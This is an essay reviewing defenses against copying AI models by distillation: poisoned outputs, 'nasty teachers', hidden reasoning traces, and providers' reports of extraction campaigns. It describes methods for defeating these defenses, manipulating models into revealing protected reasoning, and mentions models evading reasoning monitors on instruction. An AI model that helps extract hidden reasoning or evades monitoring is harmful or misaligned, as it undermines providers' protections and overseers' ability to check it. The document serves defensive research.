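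Returning only labels didn't stop people from copying larger networks either. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, copied image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a copy trained on labels alone was only 0.2 points less accurate than one trained on full probabilities. On a set of 200 bird species, the label-only copy lost up to 23.4 points.

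Their own defense alters the probabilities to push the copier's training in the wrong direction. For each input, the provider looks for altered probabilities ỹ that maximize the angle between the training step they would produce and the one the ordinary probabilities y would produce. The total change, Σ|ỹ − y|, must stay below a limit. Since the provider doesn't have the copier's model, it computes the steps on a stand-in model.

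In practice the provider picks the class that would mislead the copier most and shifts some probability to it. Suppose the model gives "cat" 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "ship" 0.1, and "ship" is the most misleading class. Mixing in a 30% weight on "ship" gives "cat" 0.49, "dog" 0.14 and "ship" 0.37, so the customer still sees "cat" on top. A 50% weight gives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, and the customer gets a wrong answer.

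The paper claims that the defense multiplies a copier's error rate by up to 85. On handwritten digits, the strongest copier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the provider's fell by less than a percentage point. On the bird dataset, the copier's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the provider's fell by 2 points.

Unusually, Orekondy and colleagues tried to defeat their own defense. Asking about each image several times, cropping and flipping the images, and changing the copier's network or training method all failed. The best countermeasure was to discard the probabilities and train only on the top label. Against a version of the defense that never changes the top label, this recovered all of the copier's original accuracy in the best case. The full version, which may change the label, still kept the copier's accuracy 9 points lower on CIFAR-10. Some of that drop probably comes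 from wrong labels, which customers also receive.

Later attackers tried to work out the original probabilities from the altered ones. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack from 2022 that averages a model's predictions over several modified copies of the same input. *QUEEN*, a defense, names two such recovery attacks as the greatest threats to it, including *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023). *DiMEx* (2026) cites a newer attack that recovers clean features from perturbed queries.

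*QUEEN* is a good example of why recovery is plausible. When a series of queries looks threatening, the provider stops returning its true probabilities p. It trains a set of stand-in copies, averages their predictions to get m, and returns something close to

p̃ = 2m − p

Training moves the copier's prediction q toward p̃. If q is close to m, the direction of that move is p̃ − q ≈ m − p, the opposite of the direction toward p. But an attacker who knows the method can also train stand-ins, estimate m, and compute p ≈ 2m − p̃. This estimate would be only approximate, because the attacker's stand-ins differ from the provider's and *QUEEN* has to adjust p̃ to make it a valid set of probabilities. *QUEEN* includes tests against both recovery attacks, which is more than most defenses of this kind include.

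### The nasty teacher

The strongest claim in this literature came from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*. They trained a "nasty teacher", an image classifier meant to give right answers while ruining any student that imitates it. Its training minimizes

error on the correct labels − ω · KL(nasty teacher, ordinary teacher)

where ω sets the strength and both models' outputs are flattened by a high temperature. (The published formula also has a scaling factor.) The teacher learns to keep the right class on top and to differ as much as possible from an ordinary teacher everywhere else. As a result it assigns high scores to a few arbitrary wrong classes. It usually lost less than 2 points of accuracy itself. No student in the main tests gained anything from it, and some collapsed to nearly zero.

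Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, defeated this defense with two methods. One flattens the teacher's scores with a very high temperature, so the false peaks stand out less, and mixes in the correct label. The other applies the defense's own training recipe to the nasty teacher several times. Each round produces a model with false peaks in different places, and averaging the models removes most of these peaks. The table gives students' accuracy with the second method.

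| Images | Teacher and student | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, small CNN | 86.31% | 87.83% | 82.27% | 87.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 75.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.22% | 3.03% | 71.66% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 55.69% | 61.00% | 0.85% | 61.01% |

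In all 13 teacher-student pairings, the student trained with the attack beat one trained without a teacher, and in six it did at least as well as a student of the ordinary teacher. For the ResNet-50 pair, distilling from the ordinary teacher improved the student by 3.32 points. The nasty teacher appeared to remove far more than that, but with the attack the student was only 0.56 points behind the ordinary teacher's student, so the defense had removed about 17% of the gain.

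Skeptical Student, an earlier attack from 2021, changed the student's architecture. It raised the ResNet-50 pair's student from 3% to 66.65%, which was still worse than training without the teacher. Anyone who stopped testing there could have concluded that the defense held.

Jandial's group then proposed a stronger nasty teacher, but the published test of it apparently used ordinary distillation, not either of the attacks the group had just invented. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports making "undistillable" versions of two language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, that scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. It tuned each teacher against a small model from the same family as the student it later tested.

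### Images, artists and jailbreaks

Libon and colleagues point to three neighbouring fields in which defenses looked strong against a fixed attacker and then failed against an adaptive one.

The longest record of broken defenses concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes, such as slightly altered pixels, that make a classifier answer wrongly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, who uses them to find which pixel changes would help. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The two defenses that held up left the gradients usable and trained the classifier on attacked images.

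After this, designers began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively.

Protecting artists' work is the closest parallel to preventing distillation, because there too the defender publishes something and wants to stop others from training on it. Tools such as Glaze make faint changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it fails to learn the artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that simple ready-made steps, such as enlarging the picture with upscaling software, could get around the protection. They judged the imitations with a user study,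 and every tool they tested failed. Artists can't add better protection to pictures that others have already downloaded, and providers can't add it to replies they have already sent, so an attacker who stored those replies can try again when better tools for removing the protection come out.

The most recent case involves defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

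### How far the record predicts

The literature over-represents defenses that failed, because a researcher who fails to break a defense has little to publish. Much of the evidence also comes from a small group of people who are very good at breaking defenses. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four papers on neighbouring fields, and Tramèr is an author of three of them and of Libon and colleagues' paper. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model copying, found no work that comprehensively compared the defenses against it. Nobody knows how many of those defenses survived a serious attack and how many never faced one. The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered all nine defenses of a certain type at one conference, two of which held.

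"Broken" also means something different for distillation. An attacker who wants one harmful reply or one wrong label needs to succeed only once, but someone training a student needs thousands of good replies, so a higher cost per reply matters much more. Returning labels alone raised the cost of copying a digit classifier a hundredfold, and it counts as a failure mainly because the total was still under $7. The campaigns that Anthropic counted would cost $800,000 at an assumed five cents per exchange. A hundredfold increase would bring that to $80 million, within the range Toner estimates for creating a leading model. But no output-level defense for language models has come close to that increase. Twice as many calls and a short script nearly defeated the weaker settings of antidistillation sampling.

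The way these defenses fail does seem to carry over to language models. The customer needs the correct answer, so the defense leaves it in place and adds something that misleads one particular way of training. The attacker then removes the addition or trains in another way. Copiers of image classifiers ignored the altered probabilities and used the labels, averaging removed the false peaks in the nasty teacher's outputs, and people imitating artists upscaled the pictures. Deleting repeated words from a language model's replies likewise removes what the defense added.

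A new defense that keeps the useful content and adds a distraction will probably fail against an attacker who knows how it works. I would put much less weight on the record of broken defenses when judging defenses that withhold content.

The bird copier lost 23.4 points because it never received some information. No recovery method can restore that information, but more queries can partly make up for the loss.

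### Testing a distillation defense

These failures suggest what a test should include. Most of the steps cost little next to building the defense.

1. State the threat model before running anything: the number of calls, the number of prompts, and what the interface allows. Assume that the attacker has read a description of the defense and lacks only its secret keys.

2. Train comparison students. One gets no distillation, one gets ordinary replies, and one gets the best data the attacker could find elsewhere, such as replies from an open model or published worked solutions. The nasty teacher's 3% student looked like total protection, but the attacker could have had 69% without any teacher.

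3. Let the attacker work on the replies. At a minimum that means deleting stray text, rewriting everything with a strong open model, asking again after wrong answers, training on the final answers alone, and adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Try these in combination, pick the best on a separate set of questions, and report that student's score. An average over several attacks flatters the defense, because a real attacker would use only the best one.

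4. Vary the student's size and family. On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-18 left a MobileNetV2 student 66 points worse off than no teacher at all, a ShuffleNetV2 student 7 points and a ResNet-18 student under 3. A test on MobileNetV2 alone would have been badly misleading. At least one student should be about as strong as the models that real copiers start from.

5. Report what customers lose. Accuracy is the easiest part to measure, but customers also pay for extra tries, slower replies and reasoning that they can't follow or check.

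6. Invite outsiders. Designers want their defense to work and tend to think of the attacks that they designed it against. The thirteen defenses that fell in 2020 had all been through some adaptive testing by their designers. Giving outsiders the code, a large set of defended replies and a cash prize would be a better test, and even a failed attempt would then be worth publishing.

7. Repeat the test when the interface changes. Libon and colleagues recommend this because a single new option, such as letting customers write the first word of a reply, can undo a defense. The same goes for a new teacher, or for a better open model that attackers can use for rewriting.

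A shared pipeline like the one Jiang built for nine simple defenses would make results comparable if it included adaptive attackers. Libon and colleagues also want papers that propose a defense to report results for several threat models. Otherwise a provider may rely on a defense that was tested against a weaker attacker than the provider faces, which they consider worse than having no defense.

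### A worked example

Suppose a provider tests a defense on a set of maths problems and gets these (invented) scores:

| Student | Score |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 45 |
| Trained on ordinary replies | 70 |
| Trained on defended replies, passive attacker | 50 |
| Trained on defended replies, best adaptive attacker | 64 |

Ordinary distillation adds 25 points (70 − 45). The defense removes 20 of them (70 − 50) against the passive attacker, so the provider could claim 80% protection. Against the adaptive attacker, it removes 6 (70 − 64), or 24%.

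Even the 24% is uncertain. With 500 test questions, the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, or 12% of the gain, if the two students' mistakes are unrelated. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 50%. Testing both students on the same questions narrows this range somewhat, and more questions or repeated training runs would narrow it further.

The measured effect of a defense also depends on what other data the attacker could use. Suppose a student model scores 58 when trained on an open model's replies, 70 when trained on the provider's ordinary replies, and 64 when trained on its defended replies. The defense cuts the provider's advantage over the open model from 12 points to 6, so by this measure it removes half of the attacker's reason for copying this provider in particular. A different baseline can give a different percentage that is also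 correct, so evaluators should state which one they use.

Neither percentage measures how much the defense costs an attacker. To find that, the tester needs to train students on several different amounts of ordinary replies and see how many a student needs to score 64. Suppose it needs 20,000 replies, which cost $1,000 at five cents each. The adaptive attacker spent $5,000 on 100,000 calls and $1,000 on rewriting, so the defense raised the price of a 64-point student from $1,000 to $6,000.

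The attacker won't pay that if there is a cheaper way to the same score. Writing C(s) for the cost of reaching score s, the defense adds

min(C_defended(s), C_alternative(s)) − C_ordinary(s)

If paying people to write solutions would produce a 64-point student for $4,000, the defense adds $3,000 to the attacker's cost rather than $5,000. For a 58-point student it may add nothing, because the attacker can already reach that score by training on the open model's replies. The test gives no price for a 70-point student, so the provider can report only that none of the attacks it tried got above 64, and how much those attacks cost.

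A sound test compares the added cost to customers with the added cost to the attacker. Suppose the defense makes customers ask 1.2 times on average to get a correct answer. Customers who spend $1 million a month on such questions would then pay an extra $200,000 a month, which is hard to justify for adding a few thousand dollars to one attacker's bill. If costs grow in proportion, an attacker working at a thousand times the scale would pay up to $5 million more, while the customers would pay an extra $2.4 million a year.

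## Experiments on hiding or summarizing a model's reasoning

Most of the defenses that attackers broke kept the useful text and added something to spoil it. A provider can instead hide the model's reasoning. The model still reasons at full length, but the customer receives only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. The reply contains nothing false or strange to filter out, so an attacker has to get the missing reasoning from somewhere else.

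### What customers see today

OpenAI began hiding reasoning in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. In its announcement, it said it was showing customers only a summary because of user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model. It argued that a developer can learn what a model is doing from its reasoning only if it doesn't train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and OpenAI didn't want to show customers unpolished reasoning. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it was teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

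Anthropic and OpenAI return only a summary of a model's reasoning to developers who use their models through an API, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Google does the same, according to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026). On programming-contest problems, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, Zhang and colleagues put the typical ratio at about 4.2. DeepSeek's R1, an open model, returns its reasoning in full, so researchers can use it to compare hidden with visible reasoning.

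OpenAI later added a safety reason in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, saying that a student model trained on harmless programming help may pick up skills that also work for attacking computer systems.

Zhang and colleagues print an example of the reasoning summary and answer that a customer receives. GPT-5.4 mini had to find the number k for which k(1, 2) + (−3, 2) points in the same or the opposite direction as (1, 2) − 3(−3, 2). The summary gives a plan to compute both vectors, set up a proportion and solve it. The answer then follows these steps, finding the vectors (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), setting (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4), and getting k = −1/3. The customer receives a complete worked solution without any false starts, doubts or checks. The missing text is probably of little use to a student model on a problem this easy, but it could be much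 more useful on a hard problem, where the main difficulty is finding the method.

### Exact traces against visible output

OpenAI's November publication also describes the most direct test of the defense. OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive computer security. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that customers normally see. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI compared the two on cybersecurity benchmarks.

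After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then gave both students some reinforcement learning, which O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, calls lightweight. This partly reversed the result. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the exact-trace student now led only when it could use the most computing power tested. With less, the student that had seen only visible content won. Asianet Newsable reports the same finding from the other side, as an advantage that persisted at higher inference budgets. (An inference budget is the amount of computing a model may spend on a task while answering.)

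One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at great length, which helps only if it has room to finish. A student trained on short summaries and actions may learn to reason more briefly. Recording how long each student reasoned could test this guess.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills for attacking computer systems. That conclusion applies to an attacker who wants the strongest possible intrusion model and will pay to run it, since exact traces kept their advantage at the highest budget. An attacker who wants a cheap model to serve to many users would have got a better student by training on the visible material. The accounts in OKDIARIO and Asianet Newsable rank the two students without giving their scores or how much either improved on its starting point, so the size of the protection is unclear. Both students may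 have learned most of their skills from the visible content. OpenAI has an interest in showing that hiding works, but reporting the reversal makes its study more credible.

Javaheri and colleagues found less protection than OpenAI did. They trained student models on data that anyone can easily get from current APIs. After reinforcement learning, these students gained as much reasoning ability as students trained on full hidden traces extracted by attacks. They conclude that a defense is likely to fail if it leaks enough for an attacker to rebuild approximate reasoning. Their students were small, so the result may not hold for the models a large laboratory would train. In both studies, reinforcement learning shrank the advantage of exact traces, but the results differ on whether any of it remained.

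### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

An attacker may be able to use a good imitation of the teacher's reasoning instead of the original. Zhang and colleagues used a method they called trace inversion, in which they trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, the teacher's answer and, where available, a summary of the teacher's reasoning. The model learned to do this from a weak open model whose reasoning is visible.

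Zhang and colleagues first targeted R1, treating its reasoning as hidden, and compared the results with those from training on its true traces. They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,000 examples each. They tested them on 500 competition maths problems and on JEEBench, a set of exam problems in physics, chemistry and maths.

| The student trained on | Qwen, maths | Llama, maths | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
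|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from R1 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from answers | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| True reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Hiding the reasoning worked well against an attacker who trained directly on the visible text. Llama gained a few points at most, and Qwen got worse. Jiang's maths result for replies without reasoning agrees with this, but it is weaker evidence because many of those replies probably had wrong answers.

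Rebuilding the reasoning recovered part of the loss. The true traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15.4 points and the rebuilt ones by 8.0, so hiding removed about 48% of the gain. For Llama on maths it removed about 54%, and for Llama on JEEBench it removed nothing. (Qwen gained only one point on maths from the true traces, too little for a meaningful percentage.)

The same attack was much weaker without summaries. Hiding the reasoning then removed about 91% of Qwen's gain on JEEBench, 85% of Llama's on maths, and all of Llama's on JEEBench. The best gain over an untrained student was 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as still effective because its students mostly beat students trained on answers alone, but training on answers alone often made students worse, and an attacker could skip it.

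Even these figures may overstate how well the attack works. DeepSeek made the weak helper model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by training a small model on R1's outputs, including the reasoning, so it had already learned R1's way of reasoning. An attacker copying a model that has always hidden its reasoning wouldn't have that help.

Zhang and colleagues next attacked GPT-5.4 mini, whose true reasoning they couldn't see. Llama scored 42.1% on the maths problems before any training, 52.4% after training on rebuilt reasoning, and 16.4% after training on the answers and summaries alone. Most of the gap between the last two scores comes from the damage done by training on answers and summaries. The attack raised Llama's original score by 10.3 points, and it used a helper trained on R1's traces. R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini (91.6% against 91.4%), and a Llama student trained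 directly on R1's traces reached 59.6%, so this attacker would have done better to use R1 alone.

A more realistic attacker wants to copy a model that is much stronger than any open one. The closest experiment used the weak helper against GPT-5.4 mini. Training on the rebuilt reasoning raised the two students' scores on the two tests by 0.2 to 6.2 points over the untrained students. The smallest gains are within the noise.

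The attack is cheap, though. Ten thousand replies from GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. Qwen started with a maths score of 71.2%, which fell to 67.0% with 5,000 replies but rose to 80.8% with 15,000. These runs again used the helper trained on R1's traces, so part of the improvement may come from R1. Still, 15,000 replies is far fewer than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, and nobody outside the large companies has shown how many replies it takes before the gains level off.

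Rebuilt reasoning helped less with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the attack on R1 raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 30.9% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 8.8%. Training on R1's true traces also lowered Llama's score, to 9.8%, so hiding the traces can't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too mathematical for the task. For short, self-contained Python functions, training on the answers alone worked much better, raising Llama's score from 20.7% to 51.2% on a different test.

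Other researchers are working on the harder case where a provider shows no summary. *RECAST* (2026) presents a method designed for interfaces that return only answers, and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also builds reasoning from a question and its final answer. If such methods close the gap that Zhang and colleagues' results leave, withdrawing the summaries would offer little defense.

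### What withholding can protect

The argument that outputs useful to customers are also useful to attackers is weaker here, because many customers don't need the text that the provider withholds. Cleaning up the replies worked against antidistillation sampling, but it doesn't help the attacker recover withheld reasoning. The attacker has to rebuild the trace from the question, the answer, the summary and their own model, so it can't contain anything more about how the teacher reasoned. If a problem is too hard for the attacker's model, the rebuilt text may sound right but leave out the crucial step. This probably explains why a weak helper with no summaries gained so little.

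So the length and detail of the summary matter a good deal. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a small student agent, Qwen3-4B, on the actions of a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B, without its reasoning. The student's success rate on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%.

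The same experiments show how much a provider exposes when its model takes actions for customers. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using only the visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and the summaries that its API returns. The student rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects. It still reasoned in its own style but acted like the teacher. The 41-point gain on AppWorld is large for this literature, though the student started with low scores and had a lot of room to improve. These results don't show how much more the full reasoning would have taught.

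An attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a student without seeing the teacher's reasoning. The teacher's final answers are enough to score the student's attempts at maths problems, and tests, which the teacher can also write, are enough to score its programs. Hiding the reasoning still slows the attacker down, because the student has to find the methods by itself.

The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who submit a candidate chain of reasoning and ask the teacher model to criticise and improve it. The improvements appear in the model's ordinary answer and show the attacker how the stronger model would approach the problem. A provider that refused such requests would also turn away teachers marking homework and researchers checking a proof.

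Hiding reasoning is therefore best judged as a way to make copying uneconomic or slow. Unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026) cites a researcher at a large Chinese technology company who said that useful data which once took one attempt may now take ten, though this reflects all of the American providers' recent countermeasures together. Some of those countermeasures exist because attackers try to make models reveal the hidden reasoning, and success would defeat the defense.

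### What customers, researchers and developers lose

Customers can't check reasoning they can't read, and a summary is an imperfect substitute. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary. The paper compared summaries with the hidden reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found artifacts consistent with this. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. The model may have seen these public problems before. A customer who reads a tidy derivation can't tell that the model started from the answer.

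Customers can often check a maths answer directly, but it is harder to check the work of an agent that runs for hours on a company's systems. O’Shei, who works on AI and robotics, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He concedes that reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to a model's behaviour. But he writes that it is often the first sign that an agent is going astray, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anyone stops it. This delay could matter more than any loss of accuracy, and benchmark scores don't measure it.

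Users don't always want raw reasoning, however. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared R1's traces with summaries and with explanations written afterwards, and the traces were more verbose. A good summary saves a reader time. The main complaint is that customers can't get the full text when they need it.

Providers reply that the raw text can be dangerous. According to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), hidden reasoning sometimes contains hazardous information even when the model's visible answer refuses a malicious request. A provider that showed all of the reasoning would have to police it as well as the answers. Training a model to keep such content out of its reasoning could make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing, which was part of OpenAI's case for hiding it in 2024. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI also says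 it trains its models to refuse extraction attempts while still explaining whatever a customer legitimately asks about.

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, outside researchers lose a way to study the model. OpenAI reads its models' reasoning to watch for misbehaviour, and its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls preserving this ability a core goal of its research. The overview also reports that models of this class could evade the monitoring when testers instructed them to, and that OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. While the reasoning stays hidden, outsiders who depend on these models mostly have to take the company's word for such findings. A provider could reduce this problem by giving selected researchers full traces under contract, though the traces could then leak from a few more places.

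Encrypting the reasoning also prevents developers from checking everything in their own logs. Providers typically don't store the reasoning between requests. As Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains, the provider sends the customer's software an encrypted block, and the software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. Many developers publish logs of their sessions without being able to read these blocks. The abstract that Schneier quotes reports that researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials from 315,320 blocks in public repositories. The providers have since blocked the method the researchers used.

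Measures against extraction have made encrypted reasoning blocks less portable. A block from one session used to work in another, and with other models from the same provider. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newer models, tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a developer's software edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new blocks. Software that trims long conversations to save money, or hands routine steps to an older, cheaper model, may therefore have to redo parts of a task. Moving a half-finished task to another company's model also loses the reasoning. OpenAI says the restrictions are necessary because attackers had moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and asked the model to write it out.

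## What providers report about copying on their own services

The experiments on defended outputs simulate the copier. Only providers can watch real copiers, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described copying on their services. These accounts are observational, so they can't show what would have happened without the defenses, and each company chose which of its own figures to release. They mostly cover detection and the protection of hidden reasoning, with little on altered replies, the subject of most of the research.

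### The reported campaigns

Anthropic gave the most detailed report in February 2026. It said three Chinese developers had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | What tied them to the company, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
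| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a copier gains. Sun and colleagues copied a commercial judge model with about 2,000 queries, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be plenty if it mainly wanted grades.

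Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider trying to slow copying therefore can't expect much delay before copiers start collecting data from a new model. If it adds a protection a month after launch, a copier may already have a month's worth of replies.

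Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same article mentions a memo in which OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek used disguised methods to copy American models.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The earliest activity it saw was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models until the models reproduced the protected text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored user conversations. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI linked the campaign to Moonshot AI. In November, OpenAI also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO.

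Asianet Newsable reported that by then OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen sharply over the summer. In its busiest weeks, OpenAI may have acted against about as many accounts as Anthropic had found in all three campaigns. The rise could come from more copying, better detection, or copiers spreading their requests over more accounts.

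### The joint advisory, and what the accused companies say

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusations in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claimed that distillation is the core of these companies' development work.

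For each company, the agencies list the American models they say it copied and sometimes the skills it sought. They say Moonshot, for instance, used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Some entries are puzzling. DeepSeek's list covers "late 2024 and mid-2025" and concerns training for its R1 and V3 models, yet it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have stated the period loosely. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download and run without using OpenAI's service. These entries don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry. The agencies may also have relied on records from the same providers, in which case the advisory doesn't independently confirm the providers' claims.

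DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. Its researchers told the referees of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web text used to train the underlying model would have contained some AI-written material. The denial predates the 2026 reports and covers only R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't answer most of the later accusations. Z.ai, which Anthropic accused in October of trying to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

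The providers also have a stake in how governments interpret these campaigns. Anthropic has long supported export controls on advanced chips, and argues that copying on this scale strengthens the case for them. That doesn't make the accusations false, but outsiders can't inspect the metadata behind the attributions, so readers have to decide how far to trust the company's "high confidence".

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also say that copiers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. This is plausible, since any competent team checks its training data, and those checks will often catch deliberately spoiled data too. If the claim is right, the companies that providers worry about most are adaptive attackers, and a defense that has beaten only passive attackers in research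 probably won't stop them.

### How a provider finds copying

A single request rarely identifies a copier. Anthropic gives an example, modelled on requests it saw repeatedly, that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights with complete and transparent reasoning. A consultant might well write that. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

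To see that pattern, the provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing. If accounts A and B pay with the same card, and B and C send nearly the same prompts at the same times all week, the provider can treat all three as one customer and add up their requests. If it learns who runs one of them, it has a lead on who runs the other two.

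Limiting each account's use would not have the same effect, because the accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, and a limit that low would also restrict many busy programmers. Moonshot was an exception, making 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

Copiers try to keep providers from linking their accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there use commercial proxy services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A provider can also link accounts that aren't copying. Students at one university share network addresses, and a class working on the same exercise will send very similar prompts.

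Signs of copying can also appear in traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance, throughput on the scale of a large company, and unusually heavy use of subscriptions. Heavy subscription use is a warning sign because, according to the agencies, copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription has a flat monthly price, so someone who uses it around the clock pays much less per reply than a customer who pays by the token.

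Providers also run classifiers on the content of requests and replies. Anthropic trained two of them to recognise direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. They work in two stages, which is often done to save compute, since a fast classifier can read everything and pass the doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate one. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI screens replies as well as requests. Screening replies helps catch leaks of protected reasoning when the request looked innocent.

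Together these methods use much more than the text of the queries, so the limits that Canetti and Karchmer proved don't rule them out.

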